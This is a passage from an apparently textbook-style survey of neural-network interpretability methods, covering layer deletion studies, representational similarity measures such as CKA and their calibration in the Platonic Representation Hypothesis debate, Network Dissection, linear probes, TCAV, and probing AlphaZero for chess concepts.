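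*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews similar findings. In multilingual models, the representations of different languages become more alike until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then diverge again, presumably because the last layers have to produce words in one language. The J-lens shows a comparable change in the final few layers, from abstract concepts to the next token. A low score at the last layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has failed to work something out. A high score can also mislead, since a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned.

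### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

A more direct way to test a layer is to run the network without it. This is easy in a transformer, because a skipped layer adds nothing to the stream. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in language models. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. *No Free Swap* (2026) found a group of nearly interchangeable middle layers in GPT-2 Medium, but swapping the first two layers changed the output drastically. Mathematics is the main exception to this robustness. Earlier researchers removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its general-knowledge test results, but its performance on maths problems suffered.

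Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, therefore used maths problems to study Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed, as a fraction of its original size. For example, if a later layer normally adds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, to the stream but adds (3, 1) after the skip, the change has length 3 and the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

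Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers and almost none on the processing of later tokens, but it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token probabilities, with each layer working largely independently of the others. They also found no sign that the later layers were used more for harder maths problems or for questions with more reasoning steps.

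Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. They looked for the depth at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its answer, and defined it in three ways:

- the layer where contributions begin to reinforce the stream instead of cancelling parts of it (cosine similarity)
- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum
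- the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

The table gives this depth as a fraction of all layers, for the instruction-tuned models on school maths problems.

| Model size | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
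| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The fraction changes little with model size in the first column and rises somewhat in the other two. The choice of measure matters more than size. Depending on the measure, the 32-billion-parameter model refines its answer over the last quarter of its layers or the last twentieth. The two lens-based measures also share the logit lens's weakness, since a layer can look far from the final answer just because it uses different coordinates. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are unstable. For one small model, the KL measure put the transition at layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on competition maths.

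The finding that harder problems don't use more depth seems to conflict with the arithmetic prompt, where Opus 4.5 reached 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. The two studies' different measurements may partly explain this. In the Llama study, Csordás and colleagues compared easy and hard problems by scoring each layer's effect on later tokens, whereas Opus 4.5's three numbers appeared one after another at a single position. But they also examined an arithmetic problem in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and found that its later steps didn't use later layers, so the models themselves may differ. Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps, which shows that the architecture allows it.

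*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) describes a method that learns which of a model's existing layers to skip or repeat for each maths question. It raised Llama 3.2 3B's first-attempt accuracy by 0.8 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the questions. ShortGPT, which removes the same layers for every question, reduced accuracy on the easiest problems from 51.1% to 16.3%, which suggests that different questions may need different layers.

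*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports gains of 31.4 to 68.4 points on six models from searching for a good sequence of layers for each question. These figures are best read as an upper limit, because they count a question as solved if the search finds any sequence that gives the right answer, and some successes are probably lucky.

Protein models, like text models, can use their depth unevenly. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that across 26 variants of protein models, a subset of layers often did most of the useful computation.

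### Features that span several layers

A single layer may be the wrong unit for an explanation, even though it is a convenient place to take a measurement. Whatever layer 10 writes to the residual stream can still be there at layer 20, so researchers who train a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer may find the same feature ten times and mistake the copies for ten steps of a computation. Several layers can also each add part of one feature, in which case researchers can't see how it formed by studying any single layer.

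A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several layers at once:

f_i = relu(Σ_ℓ e_(i,ℓ) · h_ℓ + b_i)

h_ℓ ≈ Σ_i f_i d_(i,ℓ) + c_ℓ

Feature i has one activation, f_i, but a separate reading direction e_(i,ℓ) and writing direction d_(i,ℓ) for each layer; b_i and c_ℓ are constants. The lengths of the writing directions show where the feature is present. If they are 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 over four layers, the feature first appears at the second layer and then grows stronger. The crosscoder combines the feature's copies across layers into one entry, but it doesn't show which attention heads or feed-forward units built the feature. Because the activation depends on all four layers, the crosscoder may also assign a feature to layer 2 using information that the network computes only at layer 4.

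The cross-layer transcoders behind Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid this second problem because their features never use information from layers after the ones they write to. But they leave out attention and can merge separate steps, as in the Copenhagen example.

For image classifiers, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, keep the layers separate and measure the connections between them. Their method builds a graph for one class, such as "tow truck", from 50 images:

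1. It divides the images into regions that have similar activations, starting at the last chosen layer and splitting these regions further at each earlier one.
2. At each layer, it groups similar regions from all the images. Each group is a concept, which people can identify by looking at its regions.
3. For an earlier concept A and a later concept B, it nudges the activations for B's regions in A's direction at the earlier layer, and calculates whether they end up closer to the centre of B. The strength of the connection is the fraction of regions for which they do.

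If 45 of 50 regions move closer, the connection has a strength of 0.9. Chance would give about 0.5, so the researchers discard connections whose strength doesn't differ significantly from 0.5. In VGG16, an image classifier, "wheel" and "asphalt" both connect to a later concept, "wheel on the road". Across three networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network and fell to about two at the end, usually the object and its background.

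The graphs can help locate errors. When a classifier mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, its activations for the wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but those for the folding hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four chosen layers onwards. As a broader check, Kowal and colleagues suppressed concept directions in several networks. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions.

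This test supports the concepts more than the connections. The connection strengths correlate with the class scores, but they come from gradients, so they describe only the effects of very small changes. They also don't show how the weights combine a wheel with asphalt. Users choose the layers, and a graph of every layer takes about 36 hours to compute for one class, compared with 15 minutes for four layers.

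## Scoring how similar two layers or two networks are

Because units are numbered arbitrarily, researchers can't match two layers unit by unit. Similarity scores instead compare whole layers, either within one network or across two. Researchers record each layer's activations on the same n inputs in a table, with one row per input and one column per unit. They subtract each column's average to get two centred tables, X and Y, and then compute a single number from the pair. The layers may have different widths, but each row must correspond to the same input in both tables, or to a matched pair such as a photograph and its caption.

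### Four measures

The measures differ mainly in which differences between X and Y they ignore. The definitions below follow *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with those it has already found, and averages the r correlations:

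ρ_i = max over u, v of corr(Xu, Yv)

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ_1 + … + ρ_r) / r

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same score after any invertible linear map of a layer's activations, such as rotating them, stretching them or mixing units, because its search for correlated directions can undo the map. A popular variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first reduces each layer to the directions in which its activations vary most, so that small, noisy directions don't count as much as large ones.

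Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is stricter:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. The CKA score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of inputs with similar activation vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score, but stretching them in only one direction does.

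Procrustes distance rotates and reflects one layer to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations and reflections Q of ‖X − YQ‖

A distance of 0 means a perfect fit. The distance also depends on scale unless researchers first rescale both layers to the same overall size.

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) looks only at which inputs lie close together. For each input i, it finds the k nearest other inputs in X and in Y, and calculates what fraction of them the two sets share:

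mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

It ignores every change that leaves the sets of neighbours the same, including large changes in the distances.

### Scores for the two |z| networks

Networks A and B, the two that compute |z|, have these activations at five inputs:

| z | A's units: relu(z), relu(−z) | B's units: relu(z), relu(z + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
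| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 |

Every canonical correlation is 1 because each layer is exactly a linear function of the other plus a constant. The squared entries of XᵀY add up to 3.9675, those of XᵀX to 1.685 and those of YᵀY to 10.015, so the CKA score is 3.9675 / √(1.685 × 10.015), or 0.97.

Now multiply the weight into B's first unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. B then computes 0.2 relu(10z) − relu(z + 1) + 1. As always with such rescaling, the output is unchanged, and B still reaches it by the same steps. But the first unit's activations are ten times larger, and most of the scores change:

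| Measure | A and B | A and rescaled B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.71 | 8.03 |
| mKNN with k = 2 | 1 | 0.9 |

CCA correctly indicates that the two layers contain the same information, but this doesn't mean the networks work alike, because switching off the second unit affects them differently. CKA fell to 0.82 even though B's computation did not change, so the fall isn't evidence of a different computation either.

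### Moving the score without changing the function

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and contain the same essential components in each layer, yet have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to 0. Scaling or duplicating units changes how much each component counts toward CKA, and adding a redundant feature can introduce a direction that the other network lacks.

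Adding a single unit that has no effect on a network's output can sharply lower CKA. Suppose a copy of network A has a third unit that responds to some irrelevant part of the input and has an outgoing weight of zero. If this unit's activations at the five inputs are 3, 0, 4, 0 and 3, they are uncorrelated with those of the other two units. CKA between A and its copy is then 0.09, but the two canonical correlations are still 1 because the copy contains both of A's units.

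Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted networks that solve a task in a new way, so they trained a reference network and then trained others with a penalty for having similar hidden activity. They penalised how well a linear map could predict the reference network's activity from the new network's. Irrelevant extra activity doesn't lower that score, whereas with CKA a network could have reduced the penalty by keeping the reference solution in one part of its activity and filling the rest with irrelevant signals.

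In one of their tasks, a network receives two noisy signals and must keep a running total of whichever one a cue selects. All 40 networks trained without the penalty stored the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states, while those trained with it used oscillating activity. Here a low score corresponded to a different mechanism, which the researchers confirmed by studying the dynamics directly.

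*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks on three tasks and found that both SVCCA and CKA grouped them by architecture. Qian and Pehlevan note, however, that the stable states of networks with different architectures often show that they implement the same solution. We therefore can't tell from a similarity score alone whether two networks differ in their solution or only in their architecture. Joining the first half of one network to the second half of another tests whether the second network can use what the first represents.

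### What CKA maps showed

CKA became popular because it detected similarities that earlier measures had missed. Two networks with the same architecture and training settings but different random seeds should have similar layers at the same depth. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) recounts that Kornblith and colleagues tried several common measures on such networks in 2019, and only CKA detected this similarity.

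CCA cannot distinguish two layers when each has at least n − 1 independent units, where n is the number of inputs. Each layer can then reproduce every centred pattern over those inputs, so all the canonical correlations are 1 whatever the networks have learned. With five inputs, this happens once each layer has four independent units.

Researchers then began to calculate CKA for every pair of layers and plot the results as a grid. In 2021, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found large blocks in the grids of very wide or deep image classifiers, where long runs of consecutive layers had nearly the same representation. Also in 2021, Raghu and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, with vision transformers, which treat it as a sequence of patches. The transformers' representations were more uniform from the first layer to the last. Researchers can use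 these grids to choose which layers to study, but the grids don't show that the layers in a block do nothing, because a few simple features can dominate the score and hide smaller changes in later layers.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues used similarity scores to support their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks become more alike as they grow more capable, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind varied appearances.

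Researchers gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared the two sets of activations. Better language models had representations more like those of the vision models, even though they had learned from text.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* questions whether similarity scores can show that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable. More capable networks usually have wider layers and more of them, and Gröger and colleagues show that both can raise a similarity score even when the representations are unrelated.

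### How width raises the score

Suppose X and Y contain nothing but independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each has n inputs and d units. The expected size of CKA can be worked out from its three parts:

1. XᵀY has d² entries. Each is a sum of random products that averages zero, but its square averages n − 1. The expected value of ‖XᵀY‖² is therefore d²(n − 1).
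2. XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal, whose squares average (n − 1)(n + 1), and d(d − 1) other entries, whose squares average n − 1. The expected value of ‖XᵀX‖² is therefore d(n − 1)(n + d).
3. The same holds for YᵀY, so the denominator of CKA is also about d(n − 1)(n + d).

Dividing the first result by the third gives

CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

CKA gives two unrelated layers of 1,024 units each a score of about 0.5 when they are measured on 1,024 inputs. With the same number of inputs, the score is about 0.2 for layers of 256 units and about 0.89 for layers of 8,192. The score rises with width because the vectors for different inputs are almost at right angles to each other in a wide layer of random numbers. In both layers, each input then resembles only itself, and CKA counts this shared pattern as similarity.

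Unlike independent random numbers, real activations usually vary mostly in a few directions, so a layer's effective width is smaller than its number of units. But measured CKA can still be too high when the layers share some structure. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two representations built partly from the same random signal. If their true CKA is 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed.

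Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. Two random sets of k neighbours share a fraction k/(n − 1) on average, whatever the width. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. (In the |z| example, with only five inputs and k = 2, chance alone would give 0.5, so the mKNN scores of 1 and 0.9 say very little.)

### How depth raises the score

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. That score tends to rise by chance alone as the number of pairs grows, and two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs.

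Gröger and colleagues show that for M pairs the expected maximum under chance is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes its spread and C is a constant. This holds even if neighbouring layers have similar scores. They also simulated pairs of "networks" whose layers contained independent random numbers. The highest CKA was clearly larger with 128 layers than with two. The two effects add up, because width raises every chance score and depth provides more of them to choose from.

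### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

The remedy is to measure the chance level for each pair of networks and subtract it. Gröger and colleagues do this by shuffling the rows of Y, so that each photograph is compared with some other photograph's caption. Each network's own activations stay exactly the same, and only the link between them disappears. The procedure for two whole networks is:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
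2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same order for all of its layers, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the second step, for example 200 times.
4. Sort all 201 scores, including T, and take the 191st as the threshold τ. At most 5% of the scores then lie above it.
5. Report max(0, (T − τ) / (1 − τ)).

If the score T is 0.6 and the threshold τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. The search for the highest score has to be repeated for each shuffle, because in the simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper networks higher scores.

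In tests on random numbers, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width and sample size, even for distributions with more extreme values than the normal distribution. The method also detected real shared signals once they were strong enough. On vision models, Gröger and colleagues held the number of images at 1,024 and found that the threshold rose with the total width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

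### Which convergence survives

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the Platonic comparison. They used 1,024 photographs with text from Wikipedia, language models from three families and vision models from five, which made 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the ranking of the language models by ability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
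|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The row for Procrustes covers only 48 of the pairs because the calculation takes a lot of computation. Unbiased CKA leaves out the comparison of each input with itself.

The neighbour measures kept their trend almost unchanged, while the global measures lost much or all of theirs. Gröger and colleagues describe the trend in CKA as having disappeared, which fits unbiased CKA better than linear CKA, where a weaker trend of 0.45 remains. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the vision and language models do have something in common. But the global measures no longer clearly show that this similarity grows with the models' ability.

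A further test used a version of CKA that concentrates on inputs lying close together. After calibration it showed no alignment. The networks increasingly share the same neighbours for each input, but not the same distances to them. Results for video models were similar. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, and neighbour overlap with language models rose with the language models' size only for the two largest video models.

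From this, Gröger and colleagues derive the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis and follows from it, since two networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

### Disputes over the re-analysis

Two replies appeared within months. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself can remove a real trend in CKA. The chance level of a maximum over layers rises with the layers' effective dimension, so the threshold is higher for larger models. This can hide a match, as in an invented example where one pair of layers scores 0.5 when chance would give 0.1, and another scores 0.45 when chance would give 0.4. The calibration compares the highest real score, 0.5, with the highest chance score, about 0.4, and gives 0.17.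 Calibrated on its own, the first pair would score 0.44.

For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, which would mean that larger models resemble vision models less. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of single models, without comparing models. When they calibrated CKA at one fixed depth, the middle or the last layer, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, and the table above supports it. Unbiased CKA already corrects for much of the effect of width, so its fall from 0.65 to −0.01 probably has a lot to do with how the calibration treats the maximum.

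You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once. mKNN is local and uses only which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarity values. They therefore built a global measure that compares the links between inputs but not their lengths. For each representation, it joins all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that connects every input, and then counts the links that the two trees share. After calibration, this overlap rose with model ability, as mKNN did.

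They then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well, by giving each link a weight of

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two representations, each divided by a typical large distance, and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets the tolerance for differences between them. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. As You and colleagues lowered τ, the scores fell and the trend flattened for both neighbours and trees. This suggests that representations converge on which inputs are related, at any scale, but not on how far apart those inputs are.

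The claim about global structure has weaker support than it appears to. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1. The trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with model size.

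Even the result for neighbours depends on the number of inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues found that mKNN collapses on larger test sets if k stays the same, and inferred that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the measure becoming stricter as the test set grows. The ten nearest of 1,000 photographs are the closest 1%, but the ten nearest of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%, so the two models have to agree on much finer distinctions. When k grew in proportion to the test set, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

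*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring from similar representations that networks represent a single underlying reality. Agreement between two networks doesn't establish what either of them represents, and part of it may come from chance correlations. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis of a single underlying reality would have to take into account how networks use their representations in tasks.

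### Too few inputs or units, and newer measures

Besides calibration, using more inputs and the unbiased estimator can reduce the effect of width. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) did both, measuring layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units on 25,000 inputs, and shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054. By the formula d/(n + d), ordinary CKA would give random layers of these sizes about 0.04 and 0.08.

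Recording too few units causes a different error, which matters most for brains, where experimenters can record only a small fraction of the neurons. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, trace both errors to self-comparisons. With few inputs, the comparison of each input with itself makes up a large share of the total and inflates it. With few units, the comparison of each unit with itself inflates ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖, which are in CKA's denominator, so the score falls. Researchers can reduce the errors, but Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of either CKA or the squared Procrustes distance is entirely free of bias.

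They propose a measure that does have an unbiased estimator. The centred kernel distance (CKD) uses the same ingredients as CKA but subtracts where CKA divides:

CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y)

In the simplest version, S(X, Y) is ‖XᵀY‖² divided by the square of the number of inputs and by the number of units in each layer. The unbiased version leaves out terms that compare an input or a unit with itself. Its error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are, so photographs don't need vastly more samples than simple stimuli.

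Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is better than other measures in general, and CKD doesn't solve the problem of rescaling. The simple version gives a distance of 0.19 between networks A and B, but 8.09 after the change to B's first unit, even though that change doesn't affect B's outputs.

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, replace distances with ranks. They find each input's nearest neighbour in one network and look up that neighbour's rank in the other. If the ranks are spread evenly from first to last, the first network provides no information about the second, and the score is 0. The more the ranks concentrate at particular values, the higher the score. The score depends on which network is used to find the neighbours, so it can also show that one representation is more informative about the other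 than the reverse.

They used it to study what makes separately trained networks similar. For simple linear networks with d inputs and n training examples, they derived the correlation between two networks trained on different noisy samples of the same task. With α = n/d greater than 1, it is

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1))

SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the training data. At an SNR of 1, the correlation is 0.8 with five times as many examples as inputs, 0.5 with twice as many, and 0.09 with 1.1 times as many. A second formula covers α below 1, where there are fewer examples than inputs. There the correlation rises above zero again, reaching 0.17 at α = 0.5. Similarity is therefore lowest when the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and on real data. Less noise always made the networks more alike,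 but networks that generalised better were not always more similar to each other. Similarity is therefore not a reliable sign of quality, although the Platonic hypothesis can suggest that it is.

### What two networks share

All of these measures return a number. A CKA of 0.7 doesn't tell anyone which properties the two networks share and which only one of them has. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a method called RSVC to answer this for image classifiers. It compares two models on one class at a time:

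1. Collect the images that the models assign to the class, cut them into patches, and run the patches through both models.
2. Approximate the first model's activations as A₁ ≈ U₁W₁. Each of the ten rows of W₁ is a direction that stands for a concept, and U₁ records how strongly each patch shows each concept.
3. Train a linear map to predict U₁ from the second model's activations, with a penalty that keeps the number of units it uses small.
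4. For each concept, correlate the predicted strengths with the real ones.

If the second model can predict the first model's "blue jay's tail" concept well, it presumably represents the tail too. The researchers then repeat the test in the other direction, using the first model to predict the second model's concepts. People identify a concept by looking at the image patches that show it most strongly. For a poorly predicted concept, they also look at the patches where the prediction was much too high or too low.

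Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested RSVC on a difference they had created. They trained two classifiers on photographs of birds, some with a small pink square added. For one model, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, so it was a useful clue. For the other, it appeared on half of all pictures, whatever the species. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first model, and the second model's ability to predict it was close to zero. Two other concepts from the first model had high similarity scores, as expected.

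They then compared four pairs of ordinary image models. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. In three of the pairs, however, some concepts mattered a good deal to one model's decisions, but the other model predicted them poorly. For the class "barbell", ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had a concept that responded to hands and arms lifting a weight. A small vision transformer could not reproduce it. Its predictions of the concept were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people near gym equipment.

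To find out whether such differences affect decisions, the researchers replaced the real strengths of one concept with the predicted ones and let the first model finish its classification. The worse the prediction, the more the output changed, but only for concepts that mattered to the decision. Unlike the other measures in this section, this test connects a difference in representation to a difference in behaviour.

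The concepts, ten directions per class, leave out part of each model's activations. The amount left out varies between models, which may explain some of the differences in the scores. A low score shows only that a sparse linear map failed to predict the concept, so the second model might still represent it in a more complicated form. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested only image models and left language models to future work.

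## Locating human concepts with labelled examples

RSVC extracts concepts first and leaves people to name them. Many researchers instead start from labelled examples of a concept and search the network for a unit or direction that responds to it.

### Matching units to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for convolutional image networks. A unit in such a network gives one activation for each position in the image, and these form its activation map. The researchers compared the maps with Broden, a collection of images with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method works as follows:

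1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These are the unit's mask.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are in both the mask and the labelled area by the number that are in at least one of them, counting over all the images.
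4. Give the unit the label of the highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 pixels as "lamp", a unit's mask covers 500 pixels, and 60 pixels are in both. Together the two sets cover 1,440 pixels, so the score is 60/1,440, or 0.042. This is above the threshold, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though its mask misses 94% of the lamp pixels and 88% of the mask lies outside them. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

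Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet classifier trained to recognise places, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. They accepted the method's label for 71% of these, compared with 91% for descriptions written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had few suitable labels for simple patterns.

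The researchers then tested whether single units match concepts better than random directions in the same layer do. They applied a random rotation to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The number of concepts found fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if most directions in the layer matched some concept. Since a network can undo the rotation in its next step, it can perform equally well with far fewer interpretable units. The test compared units only with random directions, so a direction chosen to fit a concept may still match it better than any single unit does.

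### Linear probes

A probe looks for such a direction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained one at each of many points in a network:

probe(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the vector of activations at that point. Training adjusts only W and b, not the network. Alain and Bengio used the network's own classes as labels, but any labelled property can be used. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on new photographs fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block.

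A probe's accuracy shows how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer. Later layers don't contain more information about the class, because no layer can add information that was missing from its input. For example, a linear probe on z can't separate values with |z| above 0.5 from the rest, because they lie at both ends of the range, but a linear probe on the hidden layer of network A can, because that layer's two activations add up to |z|.

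A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Alain and Bengio tested probes on handwritten digits in an untrained network, and the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% inside the network, because the random weights had already made the digits easier to separate. Researchers now often compare a probe with one trained on meaningless labels, and some erase the direction the probe found to see whether the network's output depends on it.

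Researchers now often apply probes to language models. *LPASS* (2025) uses probes on compressed models used to find security flaws in code, and gives the number of lines in a program as an example of what a probe can predict. It also lists earlier uses of probes, including studies of hallucination and attempts to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

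Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, connected a concept's direction to the network's output. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), has four steps:

1. Collect examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, along with random photographs, and record one layer's activations for both.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v points towards the concept examples, at right angles to the classifier's boundary, and has length 1.
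3. For each image x of a class, such as "zebra", calculate how fast the class score h changes as the layer's activations f(x) move along v: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
4. Report the share of the images for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer has two units. The activations for striped photographs cluster around (5, 4) and those for random photographs around (1, 1). If both clusters are round and equally wide, the classifier's direction is the line between their centres, (4, 3), which becomes v = (0.8, 0.6) at length 1. Let the zebra score be

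h = 2 relu(a₁ − 1) − a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. Now take five zebra photographs, four of which have a₁ above 1. For those four the gradient is (2, −1), and S = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. For the fifth the gradient is (0, −1), and S = −0.6. The TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. Only the signs count, so the score would be the same if the four positive values were 0.001.

A meaningless direction can score even higher. The direction (0.6, −0.8) gives positive values for all five photographs, so it scores 1. Reversing a direction flips every sign, so the opposite direction scores 0, and random directions average 0.5 however extreme their individual scores are. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this test rejected "dotted" as a concept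 for zebras despite its high score.

The scores that passed were often unsurprising, such as "red" for fire engines. Others exposed biases, such as "female" being highly relevant to the class "apron". To check the method, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures with captions, some of them wrong, and then measured their accuracy without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched how much each network depended on the picture. The researchers also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. For mild cases, the score was high for a kind of aneurysm typical of moderate cases, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate.

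Like a saliency map, TCAV has the limits of any method based on gradients.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Networks trained on human labels or text may learn human concepts simply because their training data are full of them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in its neural network (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). The network takes a position and outputs preferences over moves and an estimate of the game's result. AlphaZero combines the network with a search through possible continuations, but they did not study the search.

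They defined a concept as any function that computes a number from a position. Some of their concepts, such as king safety and mobility, came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation rules by hand. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 blocks, and at many points during AlphaZero's training. Each block has 16,384 activations, and a penalty kept the number that a probe could use small. For concepts with continuous values, the score on new positions was

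r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. As controls, McGrath and colleagues trained some probes on the raw board input and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

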